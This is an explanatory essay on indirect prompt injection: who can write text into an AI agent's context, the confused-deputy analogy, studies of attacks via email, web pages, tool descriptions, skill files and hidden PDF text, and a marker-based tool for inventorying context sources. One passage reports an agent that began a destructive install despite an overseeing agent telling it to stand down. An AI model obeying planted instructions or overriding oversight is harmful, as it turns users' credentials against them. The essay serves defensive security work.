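# Mapping Everyone Who Can Write into an AI Agent's Context

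## In what sense is everyone who writes what an agent reads one of its principals?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The model only takes in text and produces text. The software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls that the model writes and stores whatever the agent needs for later. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next step.

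Much of the text an agent reads comes from people who neither built the agent nor asked it for anything. Some of them can still steer it in practice, although nobody gave them authority over it. "Implicit principal" describes such a writer, but it is not an established term, and "principal" already has at least three meanings in the fields that deal with agents.

### One run through an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The harness builds a context containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (one fetches messages, another sends them) and the user's request. The model outputs a short piece of structured text naming the fetching tool. The harness treats this as a tool call, logs in to the mail server with the user's credentials, fetches twenty messages and adds their full text to the context. It then runs the model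 again on the whole context, and the model writes either the summary or another tool call.

By this second step, the senders of those twenty messages have written most of the text in the model's context. One message asks to move a meeting, and another is a newsletter. A third might contain a sentence asking any AI assistant that processes it to send the user's recent invoices to an outside address.

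The harness does label each piece of text with a message role (system, user, assistant or tool), which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The emails get the tool role. But the labels are part of the same stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as the request and the emails. Whether they have any effect depends on the model's training.

### Why the labels are not a boundary

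Older kinds of software can keep commands separate from other text. A web developer can pass a database its command and a customer's typed text separately, and the database will then never run the customer's text as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, drew this contrast in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

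*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, in which every token in the context passes through the same attention mechanism. This mechanism lets one part of a text affect how the model processes another, and it has no built-in type for "instruction" or "data". Developers train models to favour some roles over others, but this produces a tendency, not a guarantee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

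*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to text, and found that the role depended more on the text's style than on its label. If a command on a web page sounds like a user, the model represents it much as it would a user's words, even when it is labeled as tool output. Planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the attack's success rate against frontier models from near zero to 60%. The degree of confusion predicted success even before the model had produced any tokens, which makes it more plausible that the confusion is part of the cause.

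A second measurement supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. The statistical distance between them rises from about 0.61 at the input to about 0.91 at layer 8, then shrinks steadily towards the output. The paper interprets this to mean that the model partly separates the two kinds of text but cannot keep them separate up to the layers that control what it writes. That may be right, but the measurement covers only one small model, and a shrinking average distance does not prove that the distinction is gone.

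A model does not act on every command it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave two 70-billion-parameter models about 4,300 emails in which people had planted instructions, and neither model sent any messages in response. Models often keep instructions and data apart, but they have no mechanism that makes them do so every time.

### Indirect prompt injection

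The planted request for invoices is an example of indirect prompt injection, which means steering an agent by placing instructions in material it reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get round the system's rules. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to an application could control it by leaving text where the application was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat feature, which then ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools, and they listed email among the ways to deliver such text.

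They also observed that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", and much defensive work since has tried to separate the two again. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this effort is misdirected. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email hides no command. The risk is that the approval is false, but an agent that disregards everything in the email will also disregard genuine approvals. They argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. So even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave senders with a good deal of influence over the agent.

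### Three meanings of "principal"

In computer security, a principal is the party to whom a system attributes a request. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines principals as "sources for requests". Each resource has a guard that determines who made a request (authentication) and whether that party may have what it asks for (authorization). People cannot address a computer directly, so their requests arrive over channels, such as a network connection, and the guard must determine whom each channel speaks for. Channel A speaks for person B if a statement on A is good reason to believe that B makes the same statement.

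In the inbox example, if the agent acts on the planted sentence, it asks the mail server to send the invoices, using a connection that speaks for the user. The user may send invoices, so the server sends them. Every check has worked as designed, even though the request began with a stranger. Lampson and colleagues write "A quoting B" as A | B, and warn that A could be mistaken or lying about what B said. An accurate attribution here would be "the agent, quoting an unknown sender", but the server gets only the user's credentials.

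Lawyers and economists use "principal" to mean the party on whose behalf somebody acts. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law. Under that definition, the principal and the agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal certain duties, above all loyalty. For example, an agent who receives $10,000 to buy widgets and finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. Economists care less about duty than about control. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes the typical problem, in which a principal pursues a goal through agents who have goals of their own and whom the principal can monitor only imperfectly. Under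 either account, the sender of an email is not a principal of the agent that summarises it.

The term "implicit principal" is easily confused with "implied authority", a legal term for a kind of real authority. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail has implied authority to choose the courier, because the task reasonably includes that choice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists it alongside express authority, which the principal spells out, and ostensible authority, where the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to rely on the agent having authority. All three start with something the principal said, did or arranged, whereas an implicit principal has no such grant.

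The third meaning comes from AI developers, who use "principal" for a party whose instructions the model should give weight to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, lists three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Everybody else is a non-principal, so if a user shares an email that contains an instruction, Claude should treat the instruction as information about the email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable ranking, with an authority level for each instruction.

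"Implicit principal" mostly uses "principal" in the security sense. The sender of the planted sentence is the source of a request, though no system records them as one. In the other two senses the same person is an outsider, and this difference is the reason for having a separate phrase.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models, a compiler failed in much the same way. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected usage statistics, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its own system directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the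 debugging output over the company's billing records.

Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and could not find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the name of the billing file would have left every other sensitive file exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", carries authority from each, and has no way to keep the two authorities separate.

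An agent fits this description closely. It holds the user's credentials, as the compiler held its permission. The sender of an email supplies the words that select an action, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds that the problem now arrives through the text the user asked the agent to read.

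In Hardy's story, however, the person who ran the program caused the damage, whereas in the inbox case the person who ran the agent is the victim. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" only for cases like Hardy's, where an authenticated user lacks a permission that the agent has, such as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. By that definition the stolen invoices are not a confused-deputy case, because the user had the right to send them. The wider usage seems better here because it keeps the part of Hardy's account that applies to both cases, which is that one party chooses an act that is carried out with another party's authority.

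The comparison weakens when we turn to fixes. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would use the user's capability for the user's output and its own for the statistics, so it could not mix them up. This works because a compiler's code can keep the two capabilities separate. A language model has one context, and a tool call may depend on any part of it. That is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead of waiting for a fix. His argument is about the model, and the harness, which is ordinary software, can still enforce permissions.

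### Influence without authority

Authority is what a party is entitled to make an agent do. Influence is what a party is able to make it do. Surapani and colleagues give this distinction a usable form with two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. An implicit principal is then a writer from whom a path leads to some action in the provenance graph, and who has no place in the delegation graph. (Their own use of "principal" is broader and takes in tools and data stores. The inbox gets a layer in their hierarchy, but the people who write to it do not.)

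Defined this way, the category is large, and most of its members are harmless. A colleague's note that the meeting has moved to three o'clock should change an agent's summary of the user's email, and an agent that no outsider could influence would be useless for email. The problem arises when a writer's text determines how the agent uses powers that the user gave it for another purpose.

An ordinary request in an email can be enough to get an agent to act for the sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, and gave them to an assistant that could send mail but whose user had asked only for a summary. In one email of each pair, the sender made an ordinary request of the user, such as to confirm a meeting, and sometimes added that a reply from an assistant would be acceptable. In the other, the sender claimed an authorization that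 the user had not given, for instance by citing company policy. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 49.8% of the emails with ordinary requests and 54.0% of those with false claims of authority. It is an older open model, and the developer's instructions in the test allowed it to act where appropriate, so the exact rates will not carry over to current systems. The small difference between the rates is more telling, because it shows that the false claim added little to the effect of an ordinary request.

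A writer can also influence an agent without wanting anything from it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a research team's agent that received routine forwarded material about a software tool. When asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the answer to a real configuration problem. The lead researcher replied "continué", which in that team's bilingual chat usually meant "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and began installing at once, although a second agent with an oversight role had told it to stand down. This is a single incident, and the ambiguous reply makes it hard to tell how much the forwarded text contributed to the outcome. Still, whoever wrote that text had a part in a destructive action on a machine they had probably never heard of.

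### Shadow principals, and an objection

Legal scholarship has the related idea of a "shadow principal". Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses the term for the companies that design, build and market agents. Users think the agent is acting for them, while the developer influences it in a way Lee describes as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. Lee argues that current agency law can't deal adequately with such a party. Stocker and Lehr had used the phrase a few months earlier for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

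Shadow principals and implicit principals both influence an agent without the user's full knowledge, but from different positions. A developer shapes the agent before any user arrives, influences every run and has an acknowledged role, which in Anthropic's scheme ranks above the user's. The sender of an email has no such role, and their influence ends with the run unless the harness stores the message. Some parties are both. An advertiser, for example, might pay a developer to favour its products and also write product pages for shopping agents.

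One can fairly object to calling an attacker a principal, even an implicit one, because the word implies a status that nobody granted. In law, an agent owes its principal duties of loyalty, and in developers' documents, principals are exactly the people whose instructions an agent should follow. A careless reader could conclude that the agent owes the attacker something, and security engineers already have a safer term, "untrusted input".

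But the term describes power, not entitlement, much as a historian can call someone the de facto ruler of a country without endorsing the claim to the throne. "Untrusted input" describes only the text, and a developer also needs to know who can put text in the agent's context, what they might want and how far the agent would go for them. The objection does hold for instructions written for the model itself, which should avoid the term because in them "principal" already means someone to obey.

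## Who can write into an agent's context?

One way to list the people who can write into an agent's context is by what each had to do to gain access. Someone who emails the user needs only an address, but someone who writes a tool's description must first get the tool installed. The list is probably longer than most users expect. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) examined 12 harnesses and confirmed an average of 23.5 separate sources of text per harness.

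*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces each stretch of an agent's context to an "external context provider", such as a database, a document store or a tool. That is useful, but one provider can carry text from thousands of people. Almost anyone in the world can write through a mail server, for example. So for each group of writers, a developer needs to know its size, whether anyone could name its members and whether anything verifies who they are. It also matters whether the user sees the same text as the agent, because otherwise the user has little chance of noticing a problem.

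### Email, invitations and forms

Anyone who has a user's email address can write to the inbox. This group has no upper limit, and the user can't list its members in advance. Calendar invitations work much the same way, since many calendar programs display an invitation before the recipient accepts it. A stranger can write through a website's support form without even knowing an address.

Email has an identity check, but it applies only to the domain (the part of the address after the @). SPF lets a receiving server confirm that a domain's owner authorised the sending server, and DKIM lets it confirm that the message carries the domain's signature. A later protocol, DMARC, requires the confirmed domain to match the one in the message's "From" line. According to its current standard, Herr and Levine (2026), *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, a pass shows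 only that the domain's owner authorised the use of that domain for that message.

DMARC does not authenticate an email's writer, display name or content, and it does not catch lookalike domains. An attacker can register a domain and pass the check, and *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that whoever controls a domain can put any name before the @. Email sent from a stolen account will normally pass too. Some legitimate messages fail, so a failure does not prove fraud. If a company's website emails support form submissions to staff from the company's own domain, a pass confirms the company's identity but not the identity of the person who filled in the form.

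The user can usually read the same email as the agent, although an email's code can contain text that a mail program doesn't display. But people often use an email agent so that they don't have to open every message.

### A test of real email agents

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can do just by emailing a victim, with no access to the victim's account, device or agent. In the controlled part of the study, which they have since updated with newer models, they built email agents from four software frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested attacks with four goals: stealing private messages, sending phishing emails from the victim's account, showing the victim false content, and filling the mailbox with junk drafts or deleting mail. They tried five emails for each combination of framework, model and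 goal, and 353 of the 480 trials (73.54%) succeeded.

Four older, generic styles of injection succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials under the same conditions, and the best alternative method reached 33.13%. Much of the difference seems to come from writing the emails specifically for agents that manage mail. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers each flagged fewer than 10% of the emails.

Wu and colleagues tested 63 working email-agent applications, using their own mailboxes and invented private data. They ran every application on Gmail with each of six models, then ran GPT-5.2 on up to ten mail services per application. In all 870 combinations, the agent eventually sent a private email to the attacker's account. This took an average of 1.84 attempts in the first series and 1.89 in the second.

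The second part allowed retries, so its 100% is not comparable with the 73.54%. Retries are realistic, though, because a sender whose first email fails can send another. 57 of the 63 applications let the agent act without asking the user to confirm. The main weakness is the sample, which came from searches of GitHub and Hugging Face and may not represent the assistants that large mail providers build into their own products. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged it, but the vulnerabilities were still unfixed when the paper came out.

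### Accounts on public platforms

Issue trackers, comment sections and review sites usually require an account to post, but this is a low barrier, and millions of people may be able to post on a large platform. The platform can confirm which account posted a comment, but usually not who owns it. The account at least has a history, which a first-time email sender lacks.

The user may also see less than the agent does. On GitHub, where developers share and discuss code, an author can include comments in the raw text that the website doesn't display but an agent may receive. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found hidden text in 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, though hidden text isn't necessarily addressed to an agent.

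### Shared files, repositories and chat

Fewer people can write to a source when someone has to grant them access, and they are much easier to identify. A shared folder has a list of editors, a company chat has a list of members, and both normally require a login. These are about the strongest identity checks available for outside text.

The list shows who can add text, but not who wrote it. An editor may upload a supplier's contract or paste in a paragraph from a website, and the folder will record the editor's name. Software projects have the same problem on a larger scale. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) lists what a coding agent reads in a typical project: documentation, an instruction file that loads automatically, skill files (instructions for particular kinds of task), code comments and command output. The paper treats all of it as untrusted, because any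 contributor to the project can change these files. Some of the output comes from people outside the project. In the paper's opening example, a test file prints an official-looking notice that asks for a security key to be replaced. The file could have come from a contributor or from a compromised package that the project depends on.

A user and an agent can open the same file and read different text. A PDF viewer draws a page for the user, while the agent often gets text that a separate program has extracted from the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested PDFs in which the two differ. Some contained hidden text. Others changed the order of visible words or how the extractor decoded the font, so a user who searched the page for a hidden paragraph would find nothing, and the model would still answer from text the user had never seen.

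### The open web

An agent with web search can read text from anyone who can publish a page and get it into the search results. The search engine therefore partly determines whose text reaches the agent, but the user cannot list these writers in advance. A single page may also have several writers, such as a journalist, an advertiser and commenters.

A secure connection confirms which domain served a page, much as DMARC confirms which domain sent an email, but not who wrote it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that HTML, the language of web pages, has no standard way to record who wrote a text or what it was derived from. Many publishers name an article's author in a machine-readable block called JSON-LD, but that is only the publisher's own statement, and agents may not receive it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) placed codes in web pages and found that three AI web-fetching services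 all missed the codes in JSON-LD blocks, along with text that a page supplies only through JavaScript.

The user and the agent can each see content on a page that the other doesn't. The page can contain text that only the agent receives, and a price or correction that loads through JavaScript may reach only the user.

### Products that somebody installed

A vendor whose product the user installs has a more lasting place in the context. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside programs called tool servers. The vendor of a tool server writes into the context in two ways. When the harness connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and notes on its inputs. The harness copies this list into the context and later adds the result of each tool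 call.

A tool's description is in the agent's context from the start, even if the tool is never used, while its results enter only after the agent calls it. The description can include remarks about other vendors' tools, and users seldom have a reason to read it.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tool's description alone can steer an agent. Its 1,348 test cases, built on 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools, each combined a harmless user request with an extra tool whose description was malicious. An attack counted as a success only if the model called a different, legitimate tool to do the harm, so the malicious tool itself never ran. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of open refusals, at under 3%. The most effective type of attack, which succeeded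 46.7% of the time, kept the action the user requested but changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email.

Vendors can write into both tool descriptions and tool results, and attacks work differently in each. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that places them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed these texts in 0.1% of cases with reasoning on and never with it off. It followed texts written as descriptions in 41.8% and 14% of cases, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that a result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many standing entries and has to specify when it applies. One small model is weak evidence for this explanation, but the difference does show that attack texts written for one place may not fairly test an agent's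 resistance in the other.

The models in MCPTox are now old. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, and this time the tools actually executed. The overall success rate was 22.9%, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to steer, but this no longer holds in general. Anthropic's three newest models all stayed below 2%, while its two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate instead rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. The attack texts were fixed in advance, so a vendor who tailored a tool description to one model might well achieve a higher success rate.

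Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none checks descriptions for suspicious content or compares them with earlier versions. A user who knows which vendor they installed may therefore not know what the vendor's description currently contains.

Skills and apps belong in this group too. A skill's purpose is to instruct the agent, so its author hardly needs to disguise the instructions. An agent that operates a phone reads whatever an app's developer put on the screen. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes how such agents can also read descriptions written for accessibility software, which most users never encounter.

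### Other agents and the agent's own words

Some agents read messages from other agents, such as another company's booking agent or a sub-agent they sent to do research. The harness can usually identify which agent sent a message, but not who wrote the text that agent had been reading. Each additional agent therefore adds everyone who can write into its own context to the list of possible writers. The user may never see the messages between agents.

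The agent also writes into its own context. Its earlier replies and tool calls come back at every step, and a memory file can carry its notes into later sessions. The writer's identity is certain, but the notes may repeat what an outsider wrote. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) divides an email client's tools into those that return the user's own data, such as contacts and drafts, and those that return other people's text, such as messages and attachments. This is a sensible starting point, but drafts don't fit it well. A draft reply often quotes the message it answers, and Wu and colleagues got hijacked agents to create drafts.

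All of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks started from a tool server, but some targeted a second agent or stored memory. Attacks on a second agent succeeded in 13.3% of valid tests and attacks on stored memory in 11.5%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary tool poisoning.

### An illustration: the writers behind one office assistant

Suppose a small company's office manager uses an assistant with an ordinary combination of five context sources: an inbox, a shared folder with twelve editors, web search, a travel-booking tool server from one vendor, and a memory file.

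| Context source | Who can write there | Can the user name them? | What verifies them? | Does the user see the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone with the address | No | Domain checks, which do not cover the person | Mostly, if the user opens the email |
| Shared folder | Twelve editors, plus the authors of anything they upload or paste | The editors, yes; the other authors, often not | A login for the editors; nothing for the other authors | Usually, but a PDF can differ |
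| Web search | Anyone whose page appears in the results | No | The web address, which does not cover the author | Not reliably |
| Tool server: descriptions | The vendor | Yes | Depends on where the user got the server | Seldom |
| Tool server: results | The vendor, plus hotels and guests who write reviews | Only the vendor | The connection to the vendor; nothing for hotels and guests | Often only the assistant's summary |
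| Memory file | The assistant and the user, plus anyone whose words the assistant noted down | Only in part | Nothing for individual notes | Yes, if the user opens the file |

The office manager could name thirteen of the outsiders in the table: the twelve editors and the vendor. Almost anyone can reach the assistant through the inbox or web search, and the other sources can pass on text from people who have no access to those sources. A hotel owner in another country who has never heard of the company can put a paragraph into its assistant's context by updating a room description.

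The writers who have the most trouble getting into an agent's context may have the most influence once they do. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in simulated workplaces and ran 2,520 trials across seven combinations of model and harness. Attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time in skill files, 60.5% in emails from trusted senders and 38.4% on web pages. The order changed when they moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the OpenClaw harness to a lighter one called Nanobot, where email attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time and skill-file attacks 50%. They also wrote and refined the attacks separately for each source, so part of the difference may come from the attacks themselves. The office manager could reasonably check the tool descriptions before the web pages, but would have to test the assistant to know which matters more.

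### What an agent needs from its writers

Most of the people in the table are harmless, and the assistant relies on what they write. A colleague's spreadsheet has the travel budget, and the booking server lists the available rooms. If the office manager asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the amount and the account number have to come from the invoice, which an outsider wrote. Sequeira and Iqbal found this pattern in two test suites for agents, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where users' requests leave sensitive details of an action entirely to retrieved text.

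*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking which decisions each source may influence. A document may contribute facts to a summary, a directory may supply the address of a person the user has named, and a designated approver may authorise a release. Some writers may also give instructions. For example, a company can decide in advance that its assistant should carry out the items on a manager's task list, as long as they fall within a certain set of actions. But if a document includes a request to send a copy to an additional person, its author is trying to change who receives the information, which permission to supply facts for a summary does not cover.

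The amount someone writes into an agent's context doesn't show what role they have. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a workflow that accepts only "yes" or "no" as the answer to whether a draft is approved for external release. That one word can determine whether confidential material leaves the company. If the office assistant looks for the answer in the shared folder, it must distinguish the approver's reply from one typed by any of the other eleven editors.

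## How can a developer find every source an agent loads?

The office assistant example listed the agent's five context sources, but a developer with a real agent starts without such a list. The harness's code determines what enters the context, and vendors seldom document all of this. Some of the content, such as the names of files in a folder, doesn't look like input.

Li, Cui and colleagues built CORA, a tool that lists the sources an agent loads, and describe it in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* An AI model reads the harness's code and proposes context sources. CORA then plants random text in each one and checks whether that text appears in what the harness sends to the agent's model. The developer still has to work out who can write to each source on the list.

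### Content, role and scope

In the paper's notation, a context source is a triple, S = (s, ρ, σ). The content, s, is the text that the harness takes from the source, and this text may change from one step to the next. The role, ρ, is the message role under which the text enters the context. The scope, σ, is whether the harness applies the source to one session, to one project, or to everything the user does with the agent on one computer.

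Li and colleagues ordered both roles and scopes to study how text moves from one source to a higher-ranking or longer-lasting one, which it often did. Ordering the scopes was simple, but ordering the roles took some interpretation. OpenAI publishes an explicit ranking of five roles. Anthropic and Google have no equivalent, so the researchers inferred four levels for each company, partly from documentation and, in Google's case, from research on how it trains Gemini.

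The definition separates sources that a developer might otherwise list as one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a memory file called CLAUDE.md from the user's home folder and another from the project folder. The files have the same name and format, but the first affects every project and the second affects only one, and different people may be able to edit them. CORA therefore counts them as two sources.

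### From code to candidates

CORA starts by having OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, read the harness's source code. Codex finds the program's entry point and main loop. It then looks for the point after the harness assembles its starting context but before it processes the user's first message, which separates what loads at launch from what arrives later. It also works out the format of the harness's requests to the model, including which field corresponds to which role. Finally, it lists the places from which text could enter a request, each with a claimed role and scope.

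A language model suits this task because the 12 harnesses in the study are written in three programming languages and each has its own conventions. A conventional code analyser would need separate rules for them. But a language model can invent a source or get a source's role wrong, so CORA treats every entry as a claim to check.

### Planting markers

To check the claims, CORA has an AI assistant modify the harness so that it prints each request just before sending it. CORA then puts the modified harness in a container, which keeps tests from affecting anything outside it. For each candidate source, the assistant writes a setup recipe, such as creating a memory file in a certain folder, installing a skill or starting a small tool server. An ordinary program follows the recipe and inserts a random string as a marker. It then launches the harness, usually with a trivial message such as "hello",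 and searches the captured request for the marker.

If the marker is in the request, the agent loads that source, and the field containing the marker shows the role. The assistant never sees the marker, so it can't produce a false match by copying the string somewhere else. CORA can also stop the request before it reaches the model, because the test checks only what the harness sends. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) used similar markers to trace text from skill files through 11 agents.

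A developer can find a source's scope by launching the agent three times in two folders, for example twice in "invoices" and once in "website". If the marker appears all three times, the source applies to all of the user's work. If it appears in both "invoices" launches but not in "website", the source belongs to the project. If it appears only in the first launch, or changes between launches, the source probably lasts for one session.

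### What the 12 harnesses load

CORA proposed 463 sources. It dropped 161 because it judged that nobody could put text of their choice in them, as with a vendor's built-in instructions. It failed to set up another 20 and confirmed the remaining 282. The number per harness ranged from 15 for Claude Code to 41 for OpenClaw.

| Kind of source | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 97 | 34.4% |
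| Skills, tool servers, sub-agents and other third-party components | 79 | 28.0% |
| Memory and instruction files | 68 | 24.1% |
| Information about the environment, or text generated during a run | 38 | 13.5% |

A developer will probably think of the memory files and tool servers but may overlook the environment. When Claude Code starts in a folder under version control (a system that records every change to a project), it runs several commands and adds their output to its context. That output includes the five most recent commit messages, which are short descriptions that contributors attach to their changes. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline load the names of files in the project.

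Of the sources that CORA confirmed, 183 (65%) enter the context in the system role, which models are trained to give the most weight. Another 60 enter in the user role, 30 in the tool role and 9 in the assistant role. The system count seems to include OpenAI's separate "developer" role, since the paper's prose and its lists of files label some of the same sources differently.

The role still isn't a reliable measure of influence. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tested three open-source frameworks and found that attacks worked more often when the text was in the user's turn than in the system prompt.

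Different harnesses can also put the same kind of file in different roles. Codex and Claude Code put a project's memory files in the user role, while Cline, Qwen Code and four others put them in the system role. A developer who moves a project to another harness therefore needs a new inventory even if none of the files change.

The low number of tool-role sources is misleading. CORA confirmed none for Claude Code, although Claude Code reads web pages and files through tools, and one of the paper's demonstrations depends on this. The method seems better at finding text that the harness loads by its own rules than text that the model requests during a task. A developer who uses it should add an entry for each tool's results.

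### How much the method misses

Li and colleagues spent 40 hours listing sources by hand and found 30 for Codex and 42 for Gemini CLI. The AI-assisted reading found 28 of the 30 and 38 of the 42, with one false entry for Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues do not identify the six missed sources. They scored the results only against the hand-made lists, so a source that both the researchers and CORA missed would not lower the score.

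These figures cover only the code-reading stage. The confirmed lists are shorter, with 20 sources for Codex and 27 for Gemini CLI, because CORA drops or fails to set up some of the sources it finds.

When the researchers reviewed the 161 dropped sources, they judged that CORA had been wrong to drop five. For example, Aider, a coding agent, copies the computer's language setting into its context. CORA dropped this setting as too restricted to carry an instruction, but Aider's checks are loose enough to let a sentence through. Of the 20 sources that CORA could not set up, some need a complicated configuration, and others, such as memory files that the harness discovers while it works, appear only under certain conditions.

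A marker can also make a source look more useful to an attacker than it is, because markers are short. In later tests, some confirmed sources could not hold a longer instruction, including certain folder names and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program). These sources may still belong in the inventory, because a single word can be enough when a workflow is waiting for a yes or a no.

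### From sources to people

The next step is to look up who has permission to write to each source. It's easy to check the permissions on the wrong copy. Suppose only four maintainers can change a project's main version, and they use an agent to review changes that other people propose. During a review, the harness may run in a folder that contains the proposer's version, including any memory files the proposer has added or edited. If the project is public, anyone with an account may be able to propose a change. The list of four maintainers therefore leaves out people who can write to the files the agent reads.

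Programs running under a user's account can usually write to that user's home folder. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a warning from the MCP documentation that a local tool server "runs with your user account permissions". The vendor of every local tool server therefore belongs on the list of possible writers for the files in that folder, unless something else restricts the server. The agent itself also belongs on the list, because in 10 of the 12 harnesses, an agent running without approval prompts could change its own configuration files.

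The table below lists the roles and scopes that Li and colleagues report for four harnesses, and adds the people who could normally write to each source. It also adds a final row for a web page that an agent fetches.

| Source | Role | Scope | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI: memory file in the home folder | System | All the user's work | The user, and programs running under the user's account |
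| Codex: memory file in the project folder | User | Project | Anyone whose changes reach that copy of the project |
| Qwen Code: names of files in the project | User | Project | Anyone who named a file there, including the authors of downloaded packages |
| Kimi CLI: recent commit messages, loaded for a sub-agent | User | Project | The authors of those commits |
| Any agent with a web tool: a fetched page | Tool | Session | Anyone who can publish a page that the tool will fetch |

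For the first four rows, a developer could in principle turn the last column into a list of names, although file names in downloaded packages would take some work. Nobody can do this for the web, so the developer can only write down the rule of entry, meaning what a person must do to get text into the source and which checks the text must pass. For a search tool, the rule might be "anyone who can publish a page that appears in the first ten results". For an inbox, it might be "anyone who knows the address and gets past the spam filter".

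A rule for who can write to a source is less informative than a list of names, but the developer can test it. They can send an email from an unknown account, or publish a page on a new domain, and check whether a marker in it reaches the context. The rule also shows how to narrow the group. If the harness accepted mail only from saved contacts, the developer could list the accounts that can write to the inbox.

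A source that lists its editors may also have a rule that lets other people write to it. For example, a shared document may have six named editors and a setting that lets anyone with the link edit it. The six names then matter little, because anyone who has the link can forward it. A record of named editors goes out of date when somebody joins or leaves, while a record of the rule goes out of date when somebody alters a setting or the provider changes how the product works.

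### When the code is closed

CORA needs source code to propose candidates and to add the instructions that print each request. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source in the usual way, so Li and colleagues used code from a source map in the package it distributed. A source map is a file that links a program's released form to its original code, and a developer can't count on finding one.

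If a closed harness runs on the developer's own computer and lets them set the model's address, they can route its requests through a program that logs them. The marker test then works without the source code, but the developer has to guess where to plant the markers. The logged requests can help, because any text in them that matches nothing in the inventory points to a source the developer has missed.

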